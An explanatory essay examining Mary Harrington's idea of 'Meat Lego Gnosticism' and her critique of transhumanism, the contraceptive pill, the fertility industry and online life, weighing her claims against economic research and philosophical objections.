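# Mary Harrington's "Meat Lego Gnosticism" and her critique of transhumanism

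## What the phrase means and where it came from

"Meat Lego Gnosticism" is the British writer Mary Harrington's name for the belief that the real self is inward and separate from the body, and that the body is a set of parts the self may rearrange as it likes. Harrington thinks this belief is false and harmful. She sees it in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits.

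Harrington graduated from Oxford in 2002, founded a web start-up in London in her twenties, and became a writer only after her daughter was born. Independent Women (2023), an American group that hosted her on its podcast, introduced her as a contributing editor at the online magazine UnHerd and a self-described "reactionary feminist". By that she means that women do better by accepting sex differences and mutual dependence than by pursuing ever more individual freedom. Her book *Feminism Against Progress* (2023) argues this at length, and one of its chapters is titled "Meat Lego gnosticism".

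Harrington's politics belong to post-liberalism, which blames liberal individualism and markets for weakening family, community and shared limits. Post-liberal writers disagree about a good deal, but RealClearReligion's *The Rise of the Gnostic Liberal State After Christianity* (2018) found that they all believe liberalism is "a spent force". Harrington says much the same in The European Conservative's *The Reactionary Feminist Fight against Cyborg Theocracy*, an interview about her book. Her reason is that nobody can stand outside their own situation, so there is no neutral public space and moral questions cannot stay private. She is uneasy with the word "conservative" because she thinks there is nothing left to conserve. Schliesser (2023), in *Mary Harrington on the Family*, notes that her book cites Karl Polanyi, a critic of market society, with approval and attacks Adam Smith and Hayek.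 He places her sensibility largely on a "culturally traditional, social democratic left".

Harrington proposes a mechanism by which liberalism destroys communities. Liberals commonly complain that post-liberals never explain this, and *It Is Tash Whom He Serves*, a law review article about two of the best-known post-liberals, Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule, calls their mechanism "underspecified". Harrington told The European Conservative that technology frees some part of life from its natural constraints, and then the market moves in. Her model is the enclosure of England's common land in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. She thinks the same process has now reached the inside of the human body, and Meat Lego Gnosticism is the belief that makes this look like liberation.

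### Dating the coinage

In the autumn of 2021 Harrington spoke in Orlando at the second National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the nationalist and post-liberal right. She was then a guest on The General Eclectic (2021), a podcast from the magazine The American Conservative, to discuss the speech. The programme notes, dated 7 December, list "meat-lego memeplex" among several terms she had coined (a memeplex is a cluster of ideas that spread together). It is unclear from the notes whether she used the phrase in the speech, and it does not appear in her account of the conference for UnHerd, published on 6 November (Harrington, 2021).

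So "Meat Lego" was in use by December 2021 and may well be older. The word "Gnosticism" does not appear in the notes. Harrington had added it by 2023 at the latest, when the book came out.

### The two halves

Harrington gave her plainest definition to The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site. "Meat Lego" is the idea that our bodies are not integrated wholes but "an assemblage of parts" that people can take apart, put back together and remodel. The comparison relies on Lego bricks being interchangeable. She recalls a gender clinician who said that girls who had their breasts removed could get new ones if they later wanted them. Harrington answers that a silicone implant is not the same thing as the breast that fed her daughter. Her reasoning seems to be that an organ is what it is partly because of its place in a living body, so no replacement could be the same part.

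Harrington uses "Gnosticism" to mean "a disembodied selfhood" that looks on its own body from outside. She takes the name from the Gnostics, whom she describes as early Christian sects who thought the material world evil. Nathanael Blake, reviewing her book for Catholic World Report, describes this as the belief that the true self is "ethereal" and has a right to remake its body to match. Harrington holds the opposite view, writing in an extract published by the online journal Fairer Disputations that her body "isn't something I'm in but something I am".

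Someone could hold either half of this view without the other. A strict materialist might regard the body as a machine with replaceable parts but not believe in any self beyond it, while a hermit might believe in an immaterial soul and leave the body alone. Harrington's target is the combination, in which a separate self may alter the body as it likes. She adds that this view suits anyone with something to sell. In a passage of the book that Church Times quotes, she says the Lego picture also turns men and women into "raw resource for commodification".

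Harrington coins many terms, and her readers tend to merge them. "Bio-libertarianism" is closely related to "Meat Lego gnosticism" but is better understood as a political aim, though Schliesser treats the two as names for one idea. A review in Public Discourse quotes the book's definition of bio-libertarianism, which is about extending individual freedom and self-fashioning "into the realm of the body". "Cyborg theocracy", a phrase she says she borrowed, is her name for the whole moral and political order that develops once people believe they are freest when technology underwrites their freedom. She chose the religious word on purpose. In a passage that EPPC's *The Case for Reactionary Feminism* reproduces, she describes people who suppose that technological control has made moral codes unnecessary, and who end up with a new one.

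A woman who wants surgery because she feels that her real self lives in the wrong body is thinking along Meat Lego Gnostic lines. A legislator who would let any adult buy any operation, and who has no opinion about selves, is a bio-libertarian. A society in which nobody respectable could question either of them would be a cyborg theocracy. Because the legislator's position does not depend on a self that can be separated from the body, Harrington could completely refute the woman's theory of persons without refuting the legislator's position.

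### Repair and upgrade

Surgeons replace hips with metal and plastic every day. If the error is treating the body as a set of parts, hip replacement looks like the clearest example.

Harrington does not object to medicine of that sort. She told The Daily Signal that transhumanism is any medical technology that people use to upgrade themselves "rather than fix something that's gone wrong with normal". Her test is the purpose of a treatment, judged against a standard of normal health. A drug for a failing kidney is a repair, and so is a new hip, even though the hip replaces a body part with a manufactured one. The contraceptive pill, which she calls the first transhumanist technology, removes no part but "breaks something that's working" because the user wants it to stop. Despite the Lego image, then, swapping parts does not determine which treatments she counts as transhumanist.

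Harrington doesn't object to make-up, because nobody could reasonably stop people wearing it. She does object to "invasive medical procedures", and is stricter about them than many of her allies. She sees no real difference between a mother who buys her daughter breast implants for her sixteenth birthday and one who buys her a breast removal. She considers and rejects the reply that implants at least bring a girl closer to what people expect a young woman to look like: "To me, they all fall under the order of Meat Lego."

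That is consistent, but it makes her idea of normal harder to defend. She describes normal as a general impression that any child has by the age of two or three, which is why a toddler points at an unusual-looking stranger in the street. But a toddler would not point at a woman with implants, still less at a woman on the pill. For her rule to cover those cases, normal has to mean how a healthy body works, regardless of how it looks. That definition makes other cases hard to classify. Breast reconstruction after cancer restores shape but not function, yet most people would call it repair. A vaccine given to a healthy child does not repair anything.

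Organ donation is an even harder case. One reader, commenting under Schliesser's post, wondered whether Harrington had "heard of kidney transplants or blood donations". The jibe fails for the patient who receives a kidney, since the transplant repairs a failing body. But a living donor is a healthy person who loses a healthy organ and gains nothing medically. Taken literally, this is wrong under Harrington's rule. She could reply that the donor gives up the kidney for somebody else, and that she wants to defend this kind of dependence on one another. That would be a good answer, but it would replace her rule about repair with a rule about motives.

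Harrington's critique also raises the question of why normal should have any authority. In Beatrice Institute's *Episode 83 Transcript*, an interviewer put to her the criticism that she treats whatever is natural as good. She denied it, saying she claims only that natural things exist and that people ought to be realistic about them. Yet earlier in the conversation she had said that getting things right means "living according to our nature", and had compared the hens scratching and foraging in her garden with hens in a factory farm. Here she uses nature as a standard of good and bad, which is a fairly old idea. The most charitable way to reconcile the two remarks is to read her as making a claim about consequences. She says that efforts to abolish human nature fail, and that what people tried to abolish comes back "reordered to the market". If so, whether a technology counts as Meat Lego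 depends on what it does to people over time, and a definition cannot settle that in advance. She does not want to do without modern technology, and told the interviewer that she hopes people can learn to fit it to what they are.

### Sebastian

The book calls Meat Lego Gnosticism the "great lie" that we could free ourselves from dependence on our bodies "(and, implicitly, one another)". The words in brackets need explaining, because it isn't obvious why a mistake about bodies should damage friendships and families.

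Harrington starts her explanation with her own youth. In the early days of social media, she went by the name Sebastian for a while. She told The Daily Signal that she never exactly identified as a man and did it mostly to see what it felt like. She found it freeing to make up a self online, where her past wasn't known, but she disliked asking people offline who had known her for years to see her differently. She came to feel that their perceptions "belong to them and not to me".

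She reasons from this that if I alone decide who I am, anyone who sees me otherwise is mistaken or wronging me, so I need others to see me as I see myself. But a relationship, in her view, requires the other person to form a view of me that I don't control, and if I refuse them that, I am no longer in a relationship with them. She compares the demand to that of a small child who has not yet learned that the world is not an extension of himself.

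This seems right as a point about perception, because people can't change how they see someone on demand. But much of what people ask of each other concerns conduct, so it is less clear how much follows. A woman who takes her husband's surname asks everyone she knows to change a habit, and they mostly manage it while thinking what they please about her and the marriage. Harrington's friends could have called her Sebastian in the same way. The argument has force when someone demands belief as well as courtesy. It also concerns only the self, since becoming Sebastian involved no surgery and the story doesn't depend on treating the body as parts.

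Motherhood better shows how Harrington connects the body with relationships. She told The European Conservative that a new mother wakes moments before her baby does, already responding to a need the child has not yet expressed. The mother's body and her relationship with the child are then hard to tell apart, and both contradict any idea she has of herself as a separate, self-authoring individual. Harrington concludes that she can maintain that idea only with technological help. She calls the wider pattern a "war on relationships", which she says begins between men and women, moves on to mother and child, and ends as a war with one's own body.

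### Why "Gnosticism"?

Writers on the religious right had already been using the word "Gnosticism" for some years. Robert P. George, a professor of jurisprudence at Princeton, published *Gnostic Liberalism* in the journal First Things in 2016. In *Surviving the Metaverse*, a later First Things piece on virtual worlds, Harrington calls George's essay influential. George attacks the idea that human beings are "non-bodily persons inhabiting non-personal bodies". He argues that this idea treats the body as a mere instrument and underlies the liberal positions on abortion, euthanasia, marriage and gender that he opposes. Harrington added the Lego image to this account of the body as material for the self to use, along with an interest in technology and markets that George's essay lacks.

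George also gives an argument that the idea is false, which Harrington mostly does not. He argues that when someone reads a page, seeing the words is a bodily act and understanding them is a mental one, but the same reader does both, so the thing that understands must itself be bodily. A dualist will reply that a separate mind could understand what the eyes deliver to it, and George answers that nobody can then explain how the mind and body communicate. Even if he is right, he needs the further premise that respect for a person rules out "mutilation" to justify a ban on altering healthy bodies. Someone could agree that she is her body and conclude that in changing it she changes herself, which people do all the time and often for the better.

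Historians of early Christianity have a different objection, to the label itself. Williams (1996), in *Rethinking "Gnosticism"*, argued that no ancient group's description of itself justifies the category, and that scholars should drop it. The term was apparently invented in the seventeenth century, according to *Gnosticism revisited*, Brakke's admiring review of Williams. Brakke reports that the writings show attitudes to the body too varied to reduce to "hatred", and that Gnostic ethics had room for the family. Karen King's *What is Gnosticism?* (2003) adds that modern scholars adopted the arguments of early Christian polemicists such as Irenaeus and Tertullian, who were trying to define a heresy. Some scholars have since defended the category.

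Harrington told The Daily Signal that she does not mean "strictly Gnosticism in the ancient sense", only that the modern outlook shares with the ancient one "a distaste for the real world". This answers most of the historical objections, but not Williams's, because distaste for the material world is one of the generalisations about the Gnostics that he disputes. It is safest to treat the word as a nickname. Her argument about bodies would be no weaker if the ancient Gnostics had not disliked the body, but it would lose the suggestion of heresy, which is a good part of the phrase's appeal to her Christian readers.

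Distaste may be the wrong word for the modern cases too. People who save for years for an operation and study the results in the mirror hardly seem indifferent to flesh. If the body were only a vehicle, its shape ought not to matter so much. Harrington answers in The European Conservative that such people are "radically dissociated" from their bodies, and that their underlying fantasy is to turn the body into pure information and squeeze it like plasticine. On this view, they care about the body as material to shape. That may describe some of them. But she also told The Daily Signal that yoga and running brought her back to her own body, and that the very online people she knows who have stayed sane all have some hard physical practice, with many of the men lifting weights. Weightlifters also remodel their bodies to a plan. If lifting reconciles a person to the body and surgery estranges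 them from it, the wish to change the body's shape cannot explain the difference.

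## The argument that transhumanism began with the contraceptive pill

On 19 January 2023 Harrington debated transhumanism at an UnHerd event with Elise Bohan, an AI ethicist at Oxford and the author of *Future Superhuman*. People who argue about transhumanism usually treat it as something that may happen one day. Harrington told the audience that it had begun in the middle of the last century and that Bohan's side had already won. UnHerd printed her opening speech the next morning, and it is the most compact version of her case. Harrington (2023) argued, in effect, that:

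1. Transhumanism gives human nature no special status, and holds it morally necessary to improve on that nature with technology.
2. The contraceptive pill was the first transhumanist technology, because it interrupts a healthy function, whereas earlier medicine repaired faults.
3. Nearly every adult woman in the developed world accepts this kind of technology as a condition of full personhood, and is therefore a transhumanist in practice.
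4. When technology removes a natural limit that custom or law used to manage, a market takes over.
5. Powerful people get most of the benefit from that market, and poor and vulnerable people bear the costs.
6. Transhumanism undermines the "humanist anthropology", the belief that human beings have a nature and a special worth, and so undermines the moral safeguards that rest on it.

Harrington doubted that anyone could undo this, but she asked her listeners to hold on to the humanist anthropology and to defend the people who bear the worst effects of biotechnology.

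Much of Harrington's argument can be accepted without the rest. For example, someone who thinks the pill was ordinary medicine could still accept everything she says about markets.

### The definition

Harrington hoped Bohan would accept her definition, and Bohan probably could. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Beyond our 'ape-brained meat sacks'*, Bohan calls ageing, sickness and involuntary death "tragedies of reality" and thinks humanity must become more than human to survive, which comes close to a duty.

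Other transhumanists ask for much less. The New Atlantis quotes George Dvorsky, who describes transhumanism as "very much a hands-off type of a philosophy" in which informed individuals decide for themselves with their doctors. On his view, someone who declines every enhancement has done nothing wrong. Farman's encyclopedia article *Transhumanism* (2022) locates the movement's core argument in its view of the mind and treats the remodelling of bodies as secondary. Harrington's definition therefore fits the more ambitious transhumanists best. This weakens her argument later, when she applies the definition to women who only want to avoid getting pregnant.

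### Was the pill the first?

Harrington claims that medicine was "ameliorative" until 1960 and that the pill then "set out to interrupt normal in the interests of individual freedom". *Techno Traditionalism*, an essay replying to her, objects that vaccines also give people abilities their species lacks by nature, and that the wish to exceed the normal is as old as civilisation. On vaccines, Harrington can fairly answer that they leave the immune system doing what it already does and protect a healthy child from illness, while the pill stops ovulation in a woman whose ovaries work.

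Older contraception is more of a problem for her, since people who used condoms and diaphragms also meant to interrupt normal fertility. The pill was much more effective. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that 3 per cent of women on the pill become pregnant in a year of typical use, compared with 12 per cent for the condom and 20 per cent for the diaphragm. With perfect use, the pill's figure falls to 0.1 per cent. Harrington told the Beatrice Institute about the Oneida community, a nineteenth-century commune in upstate New York where the men learned to have sex without ejaculating, and said that sexual revolutionaries won few followers until reliable birth control arrived. This is a good argument that the pill mattered more than anything before it, but it does not make the pill a new kind of thing, because the commune had the same purpose and a worse method.

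The Steinach operation, a form of vasectomy, is a better candidate than the pill for the first transhumanist technology. Surgeons sold it in the 1920s and 1930s as a way to restore youth, and W. B. Yeats had one in 1934. The surgeon cut a working duct in the hope of giving an ageing man more vigour than nature allowed him. The operation didn't work, but it fits Harrington's description and came a generation before the pill.

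The pill's history also blurs the line between repairing and interrupting. The American regulator approved Enovid, the first contraceptive pill, in 1957 as a treatment for hormonal and other medical disorders, and only in 1960 as a contraceptive. Goldin and Katz report that some single women got prescriptions by telling a doctor their periods were irregular. They took the same tablet as women with real disorders, so Harrington's label can apply only to a use of the pill, not to the pill itself. Schliesser (2023), in *Mary Harrington on sex and the Pill, part II*, complains that her book ignores the medical uses.

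### Users and believers

Bohan remarks in her book that few women call themselves transhumanists. Harrington replied that transhumanist women seem rare only because they are "so common they don't read as transhumanist".

Harrington is right about how common taking the pill is. According to Goldin and Katz, 85 per cent of American women born in 1948 took it at some point. But she defines transhumanism as a worldview, and taking the pill does not commit anyone to a worldview. A married woman who takes it because she doesn't want a fourth child may think human nature is sacred, and may even belong to a church that forbids the pill. She need not believe, as transhumanists do by Harrington's definition, that improving on human nature is morally necessary.

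Harrington's wording suggests a way round this. She says women have "implicitly accepted" that full adult personhood is "structurally reliant" on fertility-stopping technology, and "structurally" points to institutions. A law firm whose career ladder requires trainees to work through their twenties without interruption assumes that they can prevent pregnancy, whatever any of them thinks about human nature. A critic might say it would be wrong to call the trainees transhumanists, but the assumption is real, and the economic research on the pill supports it. Harrington can fairly claim that modern working life relies on contraception, but this doesn't show what "nearly every adult woman" believes.

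### How a limit becomes a market

Harrington's argument depends mostly on the claim about markets, and she takits mechanism from two older writers. The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that earlier societies tied buying and selling to custom, kinship and religion, and that industrial society separated land and labour from them. He called this "disembedding". In a passage reposted as *Transhumanism, Mothers, and Replacism of the Body* (2024), Harrington uses his word for what happens at each step of enclosure, and adds that the economic gains come with social harm that is often hard to see.

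Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, applied the idea to the sexes in *Gender* (1982). Harrington told the Beatrice Institute that her book only extends his to the digital and biotech era. Illich held that before industry, men and women almost never did the same work. Their different lives fitted together like a left and a right hand tying a shoelace. Industrial society then created the worker of no particular sex. He argued that women's structural disadvantage, which feminism set out to correct, arose only under those conditions.

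Harrington's worked example is sex. She believes that men and women, on average, want different things from a partner because only women get pregnant. Before the pill, any sexual encounter might produce a child, so families and churches had strong reasons to manage those differences through rules about courtship and marriage. In her account, the pill removed most of the risk and made the rules look pointless, but the differences remained. Without shared rules, each person had to bargain alone, and people began to exploit what the other sex wanted. Harrington calls the result the "sexual marketplace", where the old asymmetries return "in cartoon form". Pornography is her most literal example. She says that men's wish to look at young women is as old as the species, and that an industry now sells those women and gets men addicted to watching them.

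Part of this argument has good support. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concludes from trends in sexual behaviour that young women's access to the pill fuelled the sexual revolution. Some of Harrington's opponents also recognise the unhappiness she describes. Jacobin's socialist critique, *Reactionary Feminists Offer Bad Solutions to Real Problems* (2026), agrees that many women find the liberal view of sex hollow. But Harrington's book goes further, claiming that the pill made it socially unacceptable for single women to refuse sex.

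Harrington uses "market" sometimes to mean that money changes hands, as in pornography, and sometimes only that people compete for partners. Neither began in 1960. Brothels are ancient, and families who negotiated dowries put an explicit price on a match. Goldin and Katz also describe the world before the pill in market terms: a woman who put off marriage to train for a profession risked finding the best men taken, and the pill reduced that penalty because it let everyone wait. Harrington could reply that parents and priests governed the dowry system, and that disembedding means losing that government, whether or not there was a price before. This is a better version of her claim, but it raises the question of how well the old authorities treated women. Under English common law, a wife's movable property passed to her husband centuries before there were factories, which is hard to reconcile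 with Illich's dating of women's disadvantage.

Harrington then generalises from one main case to "any other embodied limit" that biotechnology might destroy, but other cases have gone differently. Smallpox was clearly an embodied limit, and no market in it developed after vaccination eradicated it.

### Who gained from the pill

Economists have studied the pill's effects closely because changes in American law created something like an experiment. Married women took up the pill quickly, and by 1965 it was used by 41 per cent of those under 30 who used any contraception. Single women under the age of majority, usually 21, generally needed a parent's consent. Around 1970, the states lowered that age or let "mature minors" decide for themselves. They did so at different times, so researchers can compare women of the same age who differed mainly in where they lived.

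Goldin and Katz used these differences to study college graduates. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Almost half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of those born in 1957. Goldin and Katz attribute part of both changes to the pill, after considering rival explanations such as feminism, legal abortion and laws against discrimination. *The Opt-In Revolution?* (2012), by Martha Bailey, Brad Hershbein and Amalia Miller, used the same kind of comparison to study pay. It found that women who had access to the pill at a younger age earned about 8 per cent more an hour by age 50. It attributes to the pill roughly a tenth of the narrowing of the pay gap between men and women in the 1980s, and almost a third in the 1990s.

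Myers (2012) disagrees about marriage and children. *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?*, an earlier version of the 2017 article, used new data on state policies and found that the pill had little effect on whether women married or had children young. Legal abortion, and laws that let young unmarried women consent to it, substantially delayed both. If Myers is right, Harrington correctly attributes the change in sexual behaviour to the pill but is wrong to attribute the change in family life to it. Both sets of results could still be partly true. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review of the evidence, points out that a girl who knows she can control when she has children may plan a longer education, even if she ends up having them at the same age as her mother did.

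Harrington has argued in the Wall Street Journal, as Schliesser reports, that the sexual revolution mainly benefited the "entrepreneurial class". The research is partly consistent with this, because law students are not a cross-section of women and Goldin and Katz looked only at graduates. But a rise in women's pay large enough to shift the national pay gap is not a benefit limited to an elite. Harrington also says that the objections to her chapter against the pill come mostly from Boomers, and she implies that they are defending their youth. They are also the generation in these studies, and may simply be reporting that the pill did them good.

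The pill's harms are harder to establish. Harrington is concerned about trafficked and impoverished women, and none of these economists set out to measure what happened to them, so a study of lawyers' careers can't refute her on that point. But she gives no evidence that the pill made trafficking worse.

### Eggs, wombs and blood

Harrington's other evidence is the fertility industry. "So far", she told the audience, "it's not rich, well-connected people who sell themselves in this way."

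She is broadly right about surrogacy. The sociologist Amrita Pande interviewed surrogate mothers at a clinic in Gujarat for *Wombs in Labor* (2014). Most came from families near or below the poverty line, and the fee equalled several years of household income. In the United States the gap is narrower, since agencies usually turn away women who live on welfare. Egg donation is different because buyers want donors with good exam results. Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher, studied just over 100 advertisements for donors in 63 American college newspapers. He reported in 2010 that the fee offered rose by more than 2,000 dollars for every extra 100 points in a college's typical SAT score. Students who responded were presumably short of money, but they were hardly at the bottom of the social order.

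Harrington doesn't address the many people who pay a surrogate or buy eggs because of problems with their own fertility. Under her own rule, their treatment is closer to repair than to upgrade. Blood plasma is a clearer example. She told the Beatrice Institute that companies take American students over the border into Mexico to give plasma for rich Californians who want to stay young. The well-documented traffic goes the other way. Mexicans cross into Texas to sell plasma, which drug companies turn into treatments for haemophilia and immune disorders. Poor people do sell parts of themselves to richer people, as she says, but some of what they sell goes to ordinary medicine, so poverty and the rules on payment seem to explain the exploitation better than transhumanism does.

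Harrington predicted that a "cure" for ageing would be "prohibitively expensive" and would mostly help the rich consolidate their wealth and power. The history of the pill counts against this prediction. It reached most women in America within a decade or so of going on sale, and Britain's health service has supplied it free since the 1970s. *Techno Traditionalism* argues more generally that rich people pay for inventions while they are costly and that prices then fall.

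Whether that would happen again depends on the kind of cure. Tablets get cheap because factories can mass-produce them. Harrington suspects that a cure might need tissue from other people, and mass production can't lower the price of tissue from young donors. Her forecast is therefore reasonable for transfusions and transplants but weak for drugs. Even a cheap drug might confirm her worry about power if it kept the people already in power there for another fifty years.

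### The safeguards

Harrington's last and most philosophical objection was to Bohan's view of human beings. In her book, Bohan calls them "ape-brained meat sacks" in need of an upgrade. If that is what people are, Harrington asked, what could be wrong with selling their organs, killing unwanted infants or engineering the masses to be docile? Bohan wants to reduce suffering, which is a humanist aim, but Harrington thinks Bohan is destroying the only grounds for caring about suffering.

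The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already offered a reply in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He argued that enhanced people could have dignity without unaltered people losing theirs. Societies have repeatedly extended full moral status to people they once denied it to, and he saw no reason why they could not do so again. Harrington's "humanist anthropology" ties special human worth to a fixed human nature, and Bostrom's argument separates the two. Someone can think the human body is badly designed and still think it monstrous to farm people for kidneys, because those people can suffer and have plans of their own.

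That works well for adults, but infants have no plans. Philosophers who base moral status on mental capacities have sometimes accepted the conclusion Harrington fears. Peter Singer, for example, has defended infanticide in some cases of severe disability. Dvorsky's reliance on informed choice does not help either, since a baby cannot choose. A destitute woman can also give informed consent to a contract that a richer woman would reject. So Harrington has found a weakness in some alternatives to her view, though she has not shown that every alternative shares it.

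If the transhumanist era began in 1960, as Harrington says, and wears away moral safeguards, we would roughly expect laws to have loosened since then. Some have, but the United States made it a crime to buy or sell organs in 1984, and India banned commercial surrogacy in 2021. Legislators passed both laws after new technology had made these trades possible, which suggests that people who live with transhumanist technology can still be revolted by what it permits.

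### Describing nature and prescribing it

In June 2023 Helen Lewis wrote about Harrington and like-minded feminists in The Atlantic, under the headline "The Feminists Insisting That Women Are Built Differently". An interviewer for the Beatrice Institute later raised the article's criticism that Harrington thinks anything natural is good. Harrington denied this, called it a "bad faith critique" and said that her opponents were the ones who jumped from what is to what ought to be.

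Her denial does not fit her own standard of living according to our nature, which she was happy to call flourishing and defined as "doing well according to your nature". Her book ends with a chapter called "Rewilding Sex", and Quillette's *Marching Backwards* (2023) reads her as recommending that women return to their natural instincts, much as conservationists returned wolves to Yellowstone. In *Imago DEI*, Harrington (2024) accuses left-wing movements of "waging war on natural difference", which suggests she thinks that difference is worth defending.

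She could drop the denial without losing much. It is not fallacious to say that a hen in a cage is badly off because hens need to scratch, and philosophers since Aristotle have reasoned about people in the same way. Dropping the denial would even strengthen her case against the pill. If she only describes nature, that case is a forecast that interfering with fertility will turn out badly, and the evidence on women's pay counts directly against it. Using nature as a standard would let her say that women have lost something even where they have gained money.

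But then she has to say which parts of human nature set the standard, and why. Jacobin accuses her and her fellow reactionary feminist Louise Perry of "biological fatalism about gender", and fatalism is a poor guide here because it is in human nature to interfere with our own biology. A reader of Schliesser's post, who had been reading studies of families before the twentieth century, said that people almost everywhere had deliberately limited the number of their children. If that is so, birth control may itself be natural to people, and Harrington is objecting to one method of it.

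## Online life, Silicon Valley and AI

Harrington traces the cyborg age to two technologies, the pill and the computer. In The Upheaval's *Mary Harrington on Female Elites, Post-Liberalism, and our Cyborg Age*, an interview from when she was still writing her book, she said that both arrived in the 1960s. In her account, the pill put the limits of human reproduction in doubt, while computing, and above all the internet, promised to end the limits on thought and even to let people "transcend embodiment itself".

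She felt the appeal of that promise early. In *Surviving the Metaverse*, her essay for First Things, she recalls being an unhappy, bookish teenager who misheard a line of Handel's *Messiah* as "all flesh shall cease together". It made sense to her because she supposed heaven would mean getting rid of the body. Novels gave her some relief, but she had to read them alone. When her family got a dial-up connection in about 1997, she found she could read and have friends in the same place without bringing her body along. She later became Sebastian in this online world.

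Someone whose friends know her only through what she types can easily come to identify with her words rather than her body. Harrington thinks nearly everyone now experiences this to a lesser degree, for instance when they answer a text while somebody is talking to them.

The only study she cites for the harm, from 2018, found that American adolescents who spent less time on screens were happier. That is a correlation, and it concerns happiness, not feeling separate from one's body. Her own history also suggests that this feeling can come before internet use, since she wanted to be rid of her flesh years before she had a modem and later took that wish online.

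### *Surviving the Metaverse*

The essay reviews a book by Matthew Ball, an investor who expects much of human life to move into a network of three-dimensional virtual worlds. These worlds would continue running after users logged off and would keep track of users' identities and purchases. Harrington complains that Ball explains at length how to build the network but hardly asks why anyone would want it.

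In Harrington's own historical explanation, modern science taught people to see the world as matter to be measured, and drove out what Max Weber called enchantment. The longing for enchantment survived in fantasy fiction, then in video games, and technology companies now sell a substitute for what the technological outlook took away. She starts with Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, which fits this explanation poorly. Spenser published its first part in 1590, thirty years before Bacon's *Novum Organum*, and was imitating much older romances full of wizards, so people evidently liked invented marvels before there was a modern scientific outlook to escape from.

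Harrington distinguishes the new Gnostics from the ancient ones, who, as she describes them, believed in one true world of spirit, more real than matter. The metaverse offers only endless private worlds that each customer can adjust to taste. It also depends on the matter it is supposed to leave behind, including processors, undersea cables, and moderators in India and the Philippines who watch footage of abuse and murder for very little pay. She compares the metaverse to the false creation that the Gnostics thought they were trapped in.

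Harrington's best illustration is James Cameron's film *Avatar*, in which a mining company that wants to dig up a beautiful planet gives a paralysed soldier a new body there. She reads the film as a Gnostic dream with a corporation behind it. She is right about the corporation, but the soldier wants a working body rather than no body at all. Almost the first thing he does in his new one is run and dig his toes into the soil.

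Ball's forecast has not fared well commercially either. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, which most people did not take up. If the longing to leave the body were as strong as Harrington believes, we might have expected more people to use it. But she argues in her essay that "the real Metaverse is already here", in the phones and feeds that people use all day.

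### Three aims

"Transcending the body" can mean at least three things, and Harrington's phrase "Meat Lego Gnosticism" fits some better than others. Critics nonetheless often treat Silicon Valley's ambitions as a single project. Gómez-Marín, in *The false religion of transhumanism*, for example, describes a "death cult" that wants to copy life, edit humanity and delete death.

Some people want to improve the body or replace its parts. North American Review's *Baby Machine* describes Aubrey de Grey as working for years on a cure for ageing. In *Ending Aging* (2007), he set out his programme, which treats ageing as an accumulation of damage that doctors could repair every so often, much as a mechanic keeps a vintage car on the road. This closely matches the "Meat Lego" part of Harrington's phrase, but it isn't Gnostic, because de Grey values his body enough to hope to keep it for a thousand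 years.

Ray Kurzweil wants to move the mind into a computer. O'Gieblyn (2017), in *God in the Machine*, quotes his promise in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) to change mortality "in a post-biological future". Kurzweil expects people to become software and survive by keeping backups. The "Gnosticism" in Harrington's phrase fits this well, because he thinks a person is a pattern that could leave this body for another machine. He is still a materialist, though, and thinks the pattern always needs some hardware. "Meat Lego" no longer applies, because there would be no limbs to rearrange. Harrington could question whether the copy is the same person. If a scan left the original patient alive, she would wake up with no sense of having gone anywhere, which suggests that the software is somebody else.

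The third aim is to build AI that takes over from humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for this and welcome it. He rejects the special worth of human beings, so Harrington's "humanist anthropology" is the relevant objection. Neither half of her phrase "Meat Lego Gnosticism" describes his view, because he doesn't propose to remodel the body or free the self from it, and the successors need not include any human minds. People can also welcome the end of the human era without loving technology. A New York Review of Books article on the critic Adam Kirsch's survey of such thinkers describes environmental pessimists among them as well as transhumanists.

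### Chickens and standing reserve

Harrington said little about Kurzweil himself in her conversation with the Beatrice Institute. The interviewer brought him up together with the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published an essay on AI, and said he couldn't see why anybody would find their vision of the future attractive. Harrington supplied the essay's title, "AI will save the world", but did not criticize it. Asked whether people who embrace nature and people who want to overcome it can ever be reconciled, she said quite possibly not. She mentioned Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought politics rests on distinguishing friends from enemies, but said things had not yet reached that point.

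Andreessen would be a poor example of Gnosticism. In his essay, he presents AI as a tool that people own and control, and he looks forward to benefits such as a patient tutor for every child. A different idea from the same interview fits the technology business better.

Martin Heidegger used the term "standing reserve" for anything people treat only as stock ready for use. His best-known example is the Rhine, which becomes a supplier of water pressure once engineers build a power station in it. Harrington applies the term to factory-farmed hens, which she contrasts with her own. She does not object to eating eggs or the occasional chicken. But factory farm owners accommodate a chicken's nature only as far as they must to keep it alive and profitable. She calls this "a profound evil" and says that people should not treat themselves or one another this way.

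This complaint extends easily to software. A designer who studies human attention only to hold it for advertisers treats users as the poultry company treats hens. Neither the designer nor the company needs a theory of the true self to do this. The complaint's main advantage is therefore that Harrington can make it without showing that anyone in Silicon Valley is a Gnostic.

The hens also raise a difficulty for Harrington. She admits that their nature developed over thousands of years of living with people and that nobody could now separate the two. Breeders have since produced meat birds to suit the factory shed, so technology has partly shaped their nature. Cooking, writing and clocks may likewise have shaped human nature. If nature changes to fit technology, it isn't enough to say that technology should fit nature. Harrington also has to say which changes were good for the creature.

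Harrington still hopes that technology can be made to suit people. In the book extract in Fairer Disputations she asks readers only to be more critical of the tools they use, and she told the Beatrice Institute that "another technology might be possible". One example she gave in that interview is working from home. Industry took work out of the household, and laptops let some couples bring it back, as she and her husband have done since Covid. She concedes that this option is open mainly to the better off. It is still a good example, and it complicates her account of life online as drawing people away from their bodies, because being online also lets a mother earn a living near her child.

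### Embryos and artificial wombs

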